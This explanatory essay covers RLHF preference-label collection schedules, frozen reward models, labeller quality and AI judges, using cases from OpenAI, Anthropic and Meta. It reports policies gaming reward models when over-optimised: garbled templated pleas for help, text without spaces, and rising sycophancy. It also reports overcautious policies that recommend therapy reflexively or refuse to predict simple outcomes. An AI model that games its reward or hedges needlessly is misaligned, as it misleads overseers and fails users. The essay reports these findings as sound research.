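That still doesn't explain why labellers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They preferred the first three sentences of the text to the human summaries even more often, at 97% and 89%. The researchers thought the human summaries were accurate and conveyed the main message better. Labellers wanted to work quickly, and the researchers suspected they took a shortcut, because seeing that a summary copies the source takes much less time than checking a paraphrase against it. OpenAI described the rule labellers seemed to follow as "if the summary copies, then select it."

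The researchers also applied reinforcement learning to a model first trained on example summaries. It copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit and 30% on news, but labellers preferred the pure copier 80% and 74% of the time. Even a reward model that predicted these labellers perfectly would therefore have favoured copying. Collecting labels continuously kept the reward model up to date with the labellers' choices but could not improve those choices.

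Ziegler and colleagues thought that poor label quality was the main limit on their results. They also thought that continuous collection had made the labels worse, because the system moved too fast for them to notice the shortcut and penalise it. This is plausible, but they had no slower labelling process for comparison.

Later evidence supports their explanation more for the Reddit dataset than for the news dataset. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues worked much more closely with their labellers, but the labellers still rated the first three sentences of news articles above the human-written summaries. The researchers examined 20 cases in which the labellers had rated the human summary much lower, and found that 13 of these summaries omitted a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. They concluded that the labellers had judged reasonably. On Reddit posts, by contrast,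 the new labellers gave simple extracts low ratings. Careless work therefore probably explains at least part of the 2019 preference for copied Reddit sentences, but it need not explain the preference for copied news sentences.

### One network for both jobs

Another way to keep a reward model up to date is to make it part of the policy. Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to train a single network with one output for writing text and another for scoring it. The scoring might have improved as the policy learned more about the task, which would have made it harder to exploit. A shared network would also have saved computation, since one pass could serve both purposes.

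The attempts to share parameters between the policy and the reward model failed because the policy had far more data. It had at least 33 episodes for every label, and training used each episode four times. Policy updates to a shared network can damage what the reward model has learned, and the researchers could prevent this only by repeating the labels many times. Matching the policy's data one for one would have meant showing the network each label about 130 times. When the reward model was separate, the researchers used each label once per fit to avoid overfitting. With many repetitions, the shared network began to memorise particular comparisons instead of learning what people preferred.

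In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one model with seven billion parameters both to write answers and to judge them. To judge, the model reads several answers and writes a score for each, and it earns a higher reward the more closely its ranking matches the recorded preferences. Because judging is now also a writing task, the same reinforcement-learning algorithm can train both skills. For the first 100 steps, the model practised only on recorded preferences and on problems with checkable answers. After that, it also wrote answers to open-ended instructions and scored them itself. Recorded preferences, checkable problems and open-ended instructions each made up a third of the data, so judging was no longer a tiny part of training.

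On AlpacaEval, the shared model scored 44.8, compared with 42.2 for a policy trained against a separate frozen reward model of a similar kind. On RewardBench, which tests how well models judge answers, a version trained without the recorded preferences scored 62, while one trained on both preferences and checkable problems scored 85. Lu and colleagues kept the judge changing along with the policy, but the preferences came from five existing datasets and no one labelled the new answers, so a mistaken preference that the judge had learned could persist.

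### The case for batches and a frozen reward model

As a compromise between a single batch and continuous labelling, Ziegler and colleagues proposed batched collection, with the reward model frozen inside each round.

The plan addresses all three complaints because the software is simpler, developers can work on one part at a time, and they can check the labels before using them. They can still refit the reward model on all the labels collected so far each time, because human data is expensive, which keeps the total small enough.

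The drawback is that the reward model goes out of date within each round. The paper doesn't test the plan or recommend a size or number of batches, although OpenAI's next summarisation project adopted it.

In support, the researchers cited *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016), in which Li, Miller and colleagues trained a question-answering bot at Facebook. In simulation, the bot did about equally well whether it learned after a few answers or after many. In one experiment, it answered a whole dataset of questions about short stories, trained fully on the feedback and then answered the dataset again. A version that imitated its own rewarded answers was right 74% of the time after the first round and 98% after the sixth.

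But one of the other methods, which learned by predicting the teacher's feedback on each answer, became unstable. From the third round onward, its accuracy swung between 100% and about 30%, because once the bot was nearly always right, the next batch contained too few corrections to learn from. Li and colleagues fixed this by balancing the kinds of feedback in the training data. Developers who collect comparisons in rounds could have a similar problem if a policy's outputs all become alike.

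This evidence offers only limited support for the 2019 plan. The bot learned directly from feedback, without a reward model, so the experiment did not test what happens when a policy trains against a frozen one. Li and colleagues also ran the repeated rounds only in simulation. From real people, they collected a single batch of feedback on 10,000 answers.

Batches also give developers time to choose what people should label. As Ziegler and colleagues pointed out, the reward model learns from labelled examples in the ordinary way, so developers can use existing batch active learning techniques, in which an algorithm selects the examples most worth labelling. The policy would generate a large pool of outputs, and the algorithm would pick a batch from it. Some techniques select examples about which the model is uncertain. Others train a classifier to tell labelled examples from unlabelled ones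 and select those least like the labelled ones. The second approach suits distribution shift because people then label the kinds of text least represented in the reward model's training data.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) introduces a rule for selecting pairs of answers, with a problem-dependent mathematical guarantee on the number of labels it needs. In practice, a reward model's uncertainty can be a misleading guide to which pairs to label, as it was on some of the 2017 tasks. When two researchers choose different summaries almost 40% of the time, the model's uncertainty about a comparison may simply reflect disagreement among people.

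## Summaries in 2020: large annotation batches and a frozen reward model in each round

OpenAI put the 2019 plan into practice in its next summarisation project. Stiennon and colleagues trained only on Reddit posts and used larger models in the style of GPT-3, mostly with 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters. They first trained these models to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Both the policies and the reward models started from the resulting supervised models.

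After that, the work proceeded in rounds, each with a frozen reward model. Policies from earlier rounds generated some of the summaries in later batches.

### How the labels built up

The project used four generations of reward model, rm1 to rm4. An appendix to the paper lists the models that wrote the summaries people compared, and adding up its rows gives the size of each round. Every round also included the human-written reference summaries.

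| Reward model | New labels | Labels so far | Other sources of the new summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| rm1 | 10,790 | 10,790 | One supervised model |
| rm2 | 31,124 | 41,914 | Newer supervised models; best of 8, chosen by rm1 |
| rm3 | 5,231 | 47,145 | A newer supervised model; best of 8 or 63, chosen by rm2; a policy trained against rm1 |
| rm4 | 17,564 | 64,709 | The final supervised models; best of 8 to 512, chosen by rm3; three policies trained against rm3 |

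(The total is 123 short of the 64,832 comparisons that the researchers give elsewhere in the paper.)

"Best of 8" means that a supervised model writes eight summaries of a post, the reward model scores them, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. This procedure, called best-of-N sampling, needs no training, so researchers get slightly optimised summaries as soon as they have a reward model.

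The researchers fitted each new reward model to all the labels collected so far, so the final one still learned from judgments of summaries from the first supervised model, which had only 750 million parameters. The researchers had no systematic plan for which policies to sample and chose whatever seemed best at the time. They thought a simpler and more orderly procedure could probably reproduce their results.

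Labellers made 41,914 comparisons, 65% of the total, before the data included any summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In the complete set, 63% of the comparisons involve only reference summaries and summaries from supervised models, 23% include at least one summary from a reinforcement-learning policy, and the rest involve best-of-N samples.

In the last round, by contrast, 69% of the new labels included a summary from a reinforcement-learning policy. Almost half compared two summaries by the same policy, which had moved either 9 or 19 nats from the final 1.3B supervised model. The final 1.3B policy started from that model and ended 18 nats away. Two policies can move equally far in different directions, but rm4 had at least learned from text at about that distance, which a single batch from the starting model would not have contained.

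This helped the larger, 6.7B final policy less, because only about 7% of the comparisons included a summary from any model of that size, and none included one from a 6.7B policy trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward model therefore had to apply what it learned from judgments of smaller policies' summaries to those of a larger policy.

### More time for each label

Because the policy did not need new labels while it trained, Stiennon and colleagues could spend time training and screening their labellers. They first compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few labellers and wrote instructions for the rest. New labellers went through paid training on a shared set of posts, and for some pairs of summaries they learned immediately which one the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who met minimum standards for speed and agreement.

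In the main work, labellers read the summaries before the post and wrote down what they took each one to mean. These "naive interpretations" revealed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story might miss. Labellers then compared the summaries on a nine-point confidence scale. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's tasks came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show labellers where they had disagreed. Labellers could also ask questions in a shared chat room, during office hours or sometimes in video calls. They earned an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they finished, which weakened the incentive to take shortcuts.

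A continuous system could also include most of these measures. But reading each summary separately slows every comparison, and feedback to a labeller helps more if it comes before their mistakes have influenced a policy.

In 2020, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on pairs of summaries from the 1.3B supervised model, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. On Reddit summaries in 2019, researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time. Labellers agreed with researchers 46% of the time according to the main text of Ziegler and colleagues' paper, and 38% according to its appendix. The figures for the two years are not directly comparable, because in 2019 people chose the best of four summaries, where two random choices match 25% of the time, compared with 50% for pairs. The 2020 figures also leave out pairs for which either person had no preference.

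We can roughly adjust for chance by placing each agreement rate on a scale from 0% for random choice to 100% for perfect agreement. On this scale, agreement among researchers hardly changed, from 48% in 2019 to 46% in 2020. Agreement between labellers and researchers rose to 54%, from either 28% using the main-text figure or 17% using the one in the appendix. The unadjusted rates within each year support the same conclusion. In 2019, researchers agreed with each other far more often than with labellers, but in 2020 they did not.

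Agreement still varied with the pair and the labeller, from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. Researchers who had discussed the comparisons with each other agreed about 95% of the time, so discussion could resolve much of the disagreement.

Batches were expected to help by letting researchers filter out doubtful labels before fitting, but when Stiennon and colleagues did this, the reward model generally became less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them still helped. Excluding the workers who agreed least with the others didn't help. The improvement seems to have come from training and selecting labellers rather than from filtering their labels.

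Over a long project, people's standards can also change with practice, and new labellers may judge differently from the old ones. The researchers called this labeller drift. To detect it, they put comparisons between supervised summaries and human-written references into most batches and tracked how often people chose each kind. If that rate changes while the two sources stay the same, the labellers or their standards have probably changed.

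The rate stayed roughly constant, within noise. However, the supervised model changed several times during the project, so a shift in the rate between two models would be hard to interpret. The check could also miss a change in how people judged the unfamiliar style of a newer policy if they kept the same standard for supervised summaries.

### One reward model for many runs

Because the reward model was frozen, the researchers could vary the KL penalty while keeping the reward the same. They trained three policies against the 1.3B version of rm3, all starting from the same supervised model, with KL penalties of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05. The policies ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from that supervised model. If the reward model had changed during these runs, each policy would have trained on a different sequence of rewards, and the effect of the penalty would have been harder to see.

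They could also compare reinforcement learning with best-of-N sampling. The KL divergence of a best-of-N sampler has an exact formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 8 this gives 1.2 nats, and for N = 512 it gives 5.2. At the same average score, labellers found summaries from best-of-N sampling and PPO about equally good, but the PPO policies had moved further from the supervised model. Best-of-N sampling is therefore a cautious way to use a reward model, but it takes a lot of compute because each summary requires N attempts.

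The researchers could also test the reward models separately from any policy. In one test, labellers made small edits that improved a summary. The 6.7B reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person did something, the model scored the original higher 97% of the time. It was less reliable when an improvement made the summary shorter, scoring the edited version higher about two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it three-quarters of the time.

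In another experiment, they fitted reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of labels raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8. If the trend continued, collecting as many labels again would add only about one point. But the experiment did not vary the policies that wrote the summaries, so it can't be used to estimate how much more a label on the current policy helps than another label on an old one.

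Stored labels can also be used to train models other than the ones they were collected for. The continuous system of 2019 had already refitted its reward models on old labels, so such reuse doesn't depend on freezing. In 2024, researchers at Hugging Face and elsewhere used the public 2020 comparisons to train reward models and policies from Pythia, a different family of language models. Their best 6.9B policy beat the human-written reference summaries nearly 80% of the time, with GPT-3.5 as judge.

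The reproduction also shows that a reward model's accuracy can vary widely across a collection like this. The training data covers 47 pairings of policies, while the validation data covers 241. The 6.9B reward model's accuracy ranged from 63% to 77% across labelling batches. The 1B model scored 77% on one batch and 51%, close to chance, on another. The original documentation doesn't describe the batches in enough detail to explain these differences.

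*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) still used the same summarisation task as a test bed. Its ordinary PPO policies, based on Pythia and Llama 2, beat their supervised models 70% and 68% of the time, with GPT-4 as judge.

### Results and costs

People preferred the 1.3B policy's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The 6.7B policy reached about 70%. The policies had learned to write longer summaries than the references, and adjusting for length lowered the 6.7B policy's figure to about 65%.

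On a separate seven-point scale for overall quality, labellers gave the top score to 45% of the policy's summaries, 20% of those from the 6.7B supervised model and 23% of the references. Without training on news, the policy also summarised CNN and *Daily Mail* articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

The 2020 models also no longer copied extensively, unlike those of 2019. The researchers measured copying as the share of consecutive word pairs in the summaries that also occurred in the post in the same order. This share was 46% for the 6.7B policy and 49% for the supervised model, so training on human choices had not increased copying.

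Reinforcement learning for the 6.7B policy took about 320 GPU-days. The training labels took thousands of hours of paid work and much of the researchers' own time. Because of this expense, Stiennon and colleagues did not also pay labellers to spend as many hours writing summaries for a supervised model to imitate. Their policies beat models trained on summaries by ordinary Reddit users, but it remained unclear whether comparing summaries is a better use of labellers' time than writing careful examples.

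### Training too hard against rm3

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far a policy can be optimised against a frozen reward model before the model's scores stop predicting labellers' preferences. They trained a range of policies against rm3 with progressively weaker KL penalties, and had labellers compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries.

With light optimisation against the reward model, people liked the summaries more. With further optimisation, people liked them much less than the reward model predicted. Eventually, people liked the summaries less as their reward-model scores rose.

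The most extreme examples come from a policy 250 nats from its starting point. In a forty-token summary, that corresponds to making each token about 500 times as probable as before, compared with about 1.4 times for the larger of the main policies. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy produced "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by a run of question marks, a complaint about his fitness and a profane plea for help. It used nearly the same template for posts about a broken fridge, a difficult roommate and a password left saved on a work computer. The researchers noted that the summaries still gave the rough gist of each post.

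The pleas for help may come from a weakness in the reward model. About 60% of the posts in the dataset come from two forums about relationships, where people often ask for advice. The researchers tested whether their final reward models scored such requests too highly. They took summaries of embarrassing stories, whose writers usually want no advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3B reward model scored the version with the question higher 66% of the time, while the 6.7B model usually scored the original higher. The extreme policy had trained against the 1.3B version of rm3, which probably had the same bias. A small bias does little harm when a reward model ranks ordinary summaries, but a policy trained with a weak penalty can exploit it in every output.

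The labels used to train rm3 could have done little to prevent this. The only reinforcement-learning policy in that data had moved 1.8 nats, and the most strongly selected samples, the best of 63, had moved 3.2. Labellers had never seen text like the output at 250 nats. Stiennon and colleagues did not report the same curve for rm4, so the paper doesn't show how much further a policy could safely move after another round of labels.

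Within the main runs, however, the frozen reward model held up fairly well. The final 6.7B reward model agreed with labellers on 70% of pairs of summaries from the 6.7B supervised model and 62% of pairs from the final 6.7B policy. Labellers' agreement with each other also fell, from 71% to 60%, with an uncertainty of about six points on the lower figure. The policy's summaries were apparently harder for anyone to tell apart, so the reward model's lower agreement does not show that it had gone out of date during training. At 14 nats, it still predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller did, although this test would miss any fault that all the policy's summaries shared.

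The KL penalty that worked in these runs is not safe in general. The Hugging Face reproduction used the same coefficient, 0.05, but two of its runs with 1B models ended about 50 and 85 nats from the initial policy. At 85 nats the penalty subtracts more than four points of reward, yet both runs still earned a higher total reward than the others. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time, and the policies had started writing whole sentences without spaces between the words. The 1B reward model was 63% accurate on the validation data, compared with 69% for the 6.9B model. A weaker reward model may have more errors for the policy to exploit.

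### Batching was only one of the changes

The new schedule may not be the reason for the improvement over 2019, because the researchers changed many other things at the same time. The models were up to nine times as large as in 2019 and, unlike the main policies of that year, started from supervised training. The researchers also filtered the posts and example summaries, replaced four-way choices with pairs, and managed the labellers much more closely.

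The researchers also changed PPO in 2020 by giving the value function its own network. This function predicts the reward that an unfinished summary will earn, and in 2019 it had shared a network with the policy. The researchers tested this change on its own and found that policies earned clearly higher rewards when the networks were separate.

Starting from a supervised model could by itself explain why the new policies copied so little. When Ziegler and colleagues started from one in 2019, their policy also copied few sentences from Reddit posts, even though they collected labels continuously during training.

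Stiennon and colleagues did not isolate the effect of batching, which would have required a second project with the same models and labellers but with labels arriving during training. They also did not compare a policy trained on one large batch with one trained over several rounds with the same number of labels. The project therefore shows that batched collection with a frozen reward model can work very well, but not that continuous collection would have done worse.

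### From Reddit posts to books and general assistants

OpenAI kept the design for its next projects. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues applied it to entire novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Their model summarises short passages, then summarises those summaries, and so on until one summary covers the whole book. Over many rounds, labellers compared outputs from the best policy available, and the researchers trained on all the data collected so far.

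New rounds had an additional purpose here because the model also had to summarise its own summaries. Whenever the model changed, its inputs at the higher levels changed too, whereas the Reddit posts had stayed the same throughout. Wu and colleagues did not measure this shift in inputs systematically, but they generally found that more training on the passages also led to better summaries one level up.

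In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then used the method to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers general requests. Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier InstructGPT models trained only on example answers. About 13,000 prompts had human-written answers for supervised training, and 33,000 had answers that labellers ranked to train the reward model. The policy was trained on another 31,000 prompts with no labels, using the reward model's scores.

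The method allowed for repeated rounds, but Ouyang and colleagues report that most of their comparisons came from supervised policies and only some from PPO policies. They give no breakdown like the one for the Reddit project. InstructGPT's data collection was therefore closer to a single batch than "repeated rounds" suggests, although some labels were collected later.

Labellers ranked four to nine answers at once to get more from each reading of a prompt. Nine answers produce 36 pairs, but these pairs are closely related because each answer appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt in the same update.

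The InstructGPT project used one reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. A 175B reward model could predict labels slightly better, but its training was less stable and PPO would have needed much more compute. People preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original 175B GPT-3.

Close contact with labellers also continued. About 40 contractors passed a screening test and could ask questions in a shared chat room. They agreed with each other 73% of the time. Reward models carried over reasonably well to other people. Models fitted to the choices of four-fifths of the labellers predicted those labellers' preferences 72% of the time and the remaining labellers' preferences 70% of the time.

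The labelling standard changed during the project, however. Labellers put helpfulness first when making the training data, but the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The reward model had learned from labels made under the earlier instructions, so training a policy against it for longer could not have taught the policy the later ones.

Labellers were also instructed to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had learned to favour such answers too strongly. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the 175B model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed several possibilities. They thought they could greatly reduce such behaviour by having people search for the policy's failures and adding those cases to the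 training data.

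## Chat assistants in 2022 and 2023: new labels every week at Anthropic and Meta

Bai and colleagues trained a chat assistant at Anthropic on a more regular schedule than OpenAI's researchers had used for summaries. For about five weeks, they collected comparisons of responses from their newest policies and updated their models roughly once a week.

### The weekly cycle

Crowdworkers asked the assistant for help with any task it could do in text, such as editing a document or talking through a decision. At each turn they saw two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

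In each cycle, the researchers put their best current policies into the chat interface and collected comparisons. They mixed these with the older data, fitted new reward models (which the paper calls preference models) to the mixture, and trained new policies against them for the next cycle. They trained the new models from scratch each time, so only the data carried over. Because the reward model stayed frozen while a policy trained against it, this was batched collection with short rounds. Bai and colleagues list updating a single reward model or policy over time among the variations they didn't explore.

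The weekly rounds came late in the project, after the researchers had collected about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of responses from the starting 52-billion-parameter model and 52,000 of best-of-N samples, usually with N = 16. The weekly rounds added 22,000. A separate set of about 44,000 comparisons came from red-teaming, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses.

Although batches leave time to check labels, Bai and colleagues checked theirs only lightly. They spot-checked the crowdworkers' writing instead of their choices between responses, assuming that people who held interesting conversations would also judge responses well. They hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with more careful checks. They later found that crowdworkers and researchers made the same choice only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's summarisation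 project.

### Weak judgments of strong answers

Bai and colleagues started the weekly rounds because their reward models were least reliable on the best responses. When they tested the models only on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They attributed this to good responses being harder to tell apart, having closer scores, and being rare in the training data. The models' predicted probabilities also became less accurate at high scores, which the researchers blamed on the shortage of data. A better policy produces more high-scoring responses, so labelling its outputs would help to supply the missing data.

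New labels did not fully solve the problem. The final reward model was trained on all three kinds of data, but it was still more accurate on held-out comparisons of the starting model's responses (74%) than on comparisons of best-of-N samples (70%) or responses from the weekly policies (67%).

Another experiment tested what happens when a policy trains against a reward model with such weaknesses. The researchers split the comparisons from before the weekly rounds into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They trained policies against the first model and used the second only to score the results. The two models' scores agreed closely for about 150,000 training samples, but then the first model's average score rose above the second's. The policies had probably found responses that scored well because of chance patterns found only in the first model's half of the labels. Larger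 reward models were harder to exploit in this way.

This test can miss errors that both models share. The same group of people labelled both halves, so if they tended to overrate confident answers, for example, both reward models could have learned to do the same. The two models' scores would then have risen together while the responses got no better.

Early in training, the gain in score was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. Bai and colleagues suggest that this is because a small change δ in the policy changes the average score in proportion to δ, but increases the KL divergence in proportion to δ². Doubling the gain therefore requires four times the KL divergence.

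The red-teaming data contained few thoughtful replies to harmful requests, and more labels of the same kind would not have filled this gap. In red-teaming conversations, crowdworkers picked the more harmful response and the chat continued from there, so the reward model learned what to avoid. Earlier in the project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the labelled data, while their helpfulness scores were still well within it. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they planned to have crowdworkers choose the better response in future.

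### Did the new labels help?

Crowdworkers compared two models by chatting with both at once and picking the better response at each turn. Bai and colleagues converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. A model with a 100-point Elo lead wins about 64% of comparisons. A one-point lead in reward-model score should correspond to an Elo lead of about 174 points, or a 73% win rate.

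Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly cycle to those trained only on the earlier data. However, Bai and colleagues point out that the newer policies also had a dataset about 20% larger and better training settings. For example, PPO made more passes over each batch of samples, and the reward model accepted inputs twice as long.

The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment, training two 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings and only helpfulness data. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses. They trained the other on the same total, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the starting model, best-of-N sampling and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model.

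This is good evidence that comparisons of better responses are more useful per label. It is weaker evidence about the weekly cycle itself, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-N sampling, which doesn't require training a new policy. The two runs also used partly different prompts, since many of the prompts came from the comparisons. Crowdworkers probably got better at the task during the project, which would have favoured the newer labels. The experiment did not vary the time between rounds, so it can't show whether monthly labels would have worked as well. Later experiments with simulated labellers tested repeated rounds more directly.

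Even the reward model from the weekly cycle overestimated how much policies improved during training. When crowdworkers compared snapshots from a single run, the Elo gains were much smaller than the reward model's scores had predicted. This was partly because the policy wrote only the final response in each training conversation, after other models had written the earlier ones. In the crowdworkers' tests, the models being compared had also written the earlier turns, which affected the prompts they then had to answer. Much of the discrepancy disappeared when Bai and colleagues scored the responses from those tests instead.

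Adding up score differences may also have exaggerated the gains. If one snapshot leads a second by two points and the second leads a third by two, the formula predicts an 88% win rate in each comparison and a 98% win rate for the first against the third. People's choices may not be that consistent.

### Keeping the responses varied

Reinforcement learning narrows the range of responses a policy gives. If people then compare two nearly identical responses, their choice provides little information. Bai and colleagues partly addressed this by deploying several snapshots of the policy at once, from different points in training and different rounds, which also let them compare the snapshots. They thought using several snapshots might improve diversity but did not report testing this.

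Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) measured the narrowing in Meta's own chat models. In *Llama 2*, they sampled 25 responses to each of ten factual and ten creative prompts at a range of temperatures, which control how random the output is. After reinforcement learning, responses to creative prompts still varied more as the temperature rose, but the model kept giving much the same answers to factual questions. Such consistency is desirable in factual answers, but it leaves labellers with less to compare.

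To keep the comparisons varied, Meta took the two responses to each prompt from different versions of the model and varied the temperature. It also included the previous model alongside the new one in the next round of annotation, so it could check whether the new one was better without a separate evaluation.

### Fourteen batches for five versions of Llama 2

Meta collected far more labels than Anthropic. Its annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. The last batch was larger than Anthropic's entire set of about 162,000. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and recorded how much better their choice was. The researchers trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

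Touvron and colleagues collected new comparisons from the latest model before each new round of policy training. They explain that every improvement changes the kind of response the policy writes, and that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it is not trained on the new kind. They cite earlier research for this claim and do not report an experiment comparing fresh labels with old ones.

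Labels arrived every week, but the researchers describe only five versions of the policy, about one for every three batches. For the first four versions, they used best-of-N sampling and trained the policy to imitate the selected responses. After that, they added PPO. A PPO run for the 70-billion-parameter model took 200 to 400 steps of about 330 seconds each, or 18 to 37 hours. At 512 responses per step, a run produced about 100,000 to 200,000 responses, all scored by a frozen reward model that had to remain reliable until the run ended.

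The third version became worse at writing rhyming poems because it learned only from the second version's responses. The researchers fixed this by including the best responses from all earlier versions in later training. They also kept old comparisons in the reward model's training data, along with public datasets about other models.

As the policy improved, annotators more often said that one response was only negligibly better or that they were unsure. Such labels are hard to predict. The helpfulness reward model was right about 81% of comparisons in which annotators had found one response significantly better, but only 55% of those labeled negligibly better or unsure. Even so, its overall accuracy was still rising with more data when collection ended.

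To detect over-optimisation, Touvron and colleagues also scored the policies with a more general reward model fitted to public datasets. The two sets of scores did not diverge. The researchers suggest that regular updates may have helped, but they had no comparison run without updates. Their own reward models also gave Llama 2 a higher win rate against ChatGPT than GPT-4 did as judge. On a separate set of prompts, human evaluators preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model to ChatGPT 36% of the time and called 31.5% of comparisons ties, so the two models were almost level.

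### How quickly a reward model went out of date

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from a later Meta project, provides the measurement that the Llama 2 paper lacks. It describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences, and the researchers refitted the reward model as each new batch arrived. They tested four generations of reward model on four batches from late 2024. The table shows accuracy on recorded conversations, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

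| Reward model includes labels up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model was much less accurate on the next batch, and refitting restored its accuracy without reducing it on older batches. When annotators chatted with the characters live, the September model's accuracy fell from 61% on its own batch to about 50%, no better than guessing, on the next three.

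The September model did no worse on the December batch than on the October one, so its accuracy did not decline steadily with time. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch captured fairly distinct preferences. The conversations also came from recent traffic, so the prompts changed along with the policy, and their effects can't be separated using the table. The table does show that a reward model can lose most of its advantage over guessing within a month, at least for playful conversation, where judgments are very subjective.

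Frequent refits also did not prevent over-optimisation within a round. The reward model scored the twelfth version's responses above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time on internal traffic. In a week-long test with real users, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The researchers now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and aim for a reward-model win rate of about 60% and no higher than 65%.

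### Who judges the responses now

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He also notes that many new teams skip human labelling because it is expensive and hard to organise.

Meta kept collecting human preference data in rounds after Llama 2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new annotations. The researchers trained the reward model on all the preference data, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. *CharacterFlywheel* continues this approach, but most other recent published recipes get new comparisons from a model instead of from people.

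Some of these recipes use a judge trained on human choices about other models' responses. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's researchers trained a 235-billion-parameter language model to reason about two responses before scoring them. They used two existing collections of human preferences, along with synthetic safety examples. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 judgments, so the software arranges the responses in a ring and compares each with the next, which takes 16. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same preference data but compares every pair. In both cases, the policy generates new responses during training, and no person judges them for the reward.

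*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes a similar judge, which the developers trained on a fixed set of preferences and froze before reinforcement learning began. For *Rufus-Air* (2026), the developers downloaded a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family instead of training their own. They used it during training to score their policy's responses to crowdworkers' prompts from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, but did not use the crowdworkers' choices.

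Human judgments still influenced that reward model by guiding the choice of examples, though AI supplied most of the labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used a small set of human-verified comparisons to find the model's mistakes, then looked for similar pairs in a much larger pool and had language models label them.

Other recipes use no human comparisons. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers sampled several responses from each of their supervised models and had another model, gpt-oss-120b, score them, usually from 1 to 10. They kept pairs with large score differences for DPO. This is single-batch collection with an AI labeller, since the developers collect the responses from the starting model before DPO begins.

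*Olmo 3* (2025) partly relies on a simpler rule, that a strong model's response is better than a weak model's. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 125,000 such pairs in Olmo 3's preference data, in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. GPT judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 are longer conversations. The strong-versus-weak pairs need no judge, but neither response comes from the model being trained. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs led to less sycophantic agreement than training only on the strong-versus-weak pairs.

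## Simulated labellers: how a frozen reward model fails and what new rounds repair

To measure how far a policy can safely train against a frozen reward model, researchers need enough human judgments to detect small differences, collected at many points in many training runs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by simulating the labellers. Other researchers have since used the same design to test repeated rounds of labelling.

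### A large reward model in place of people

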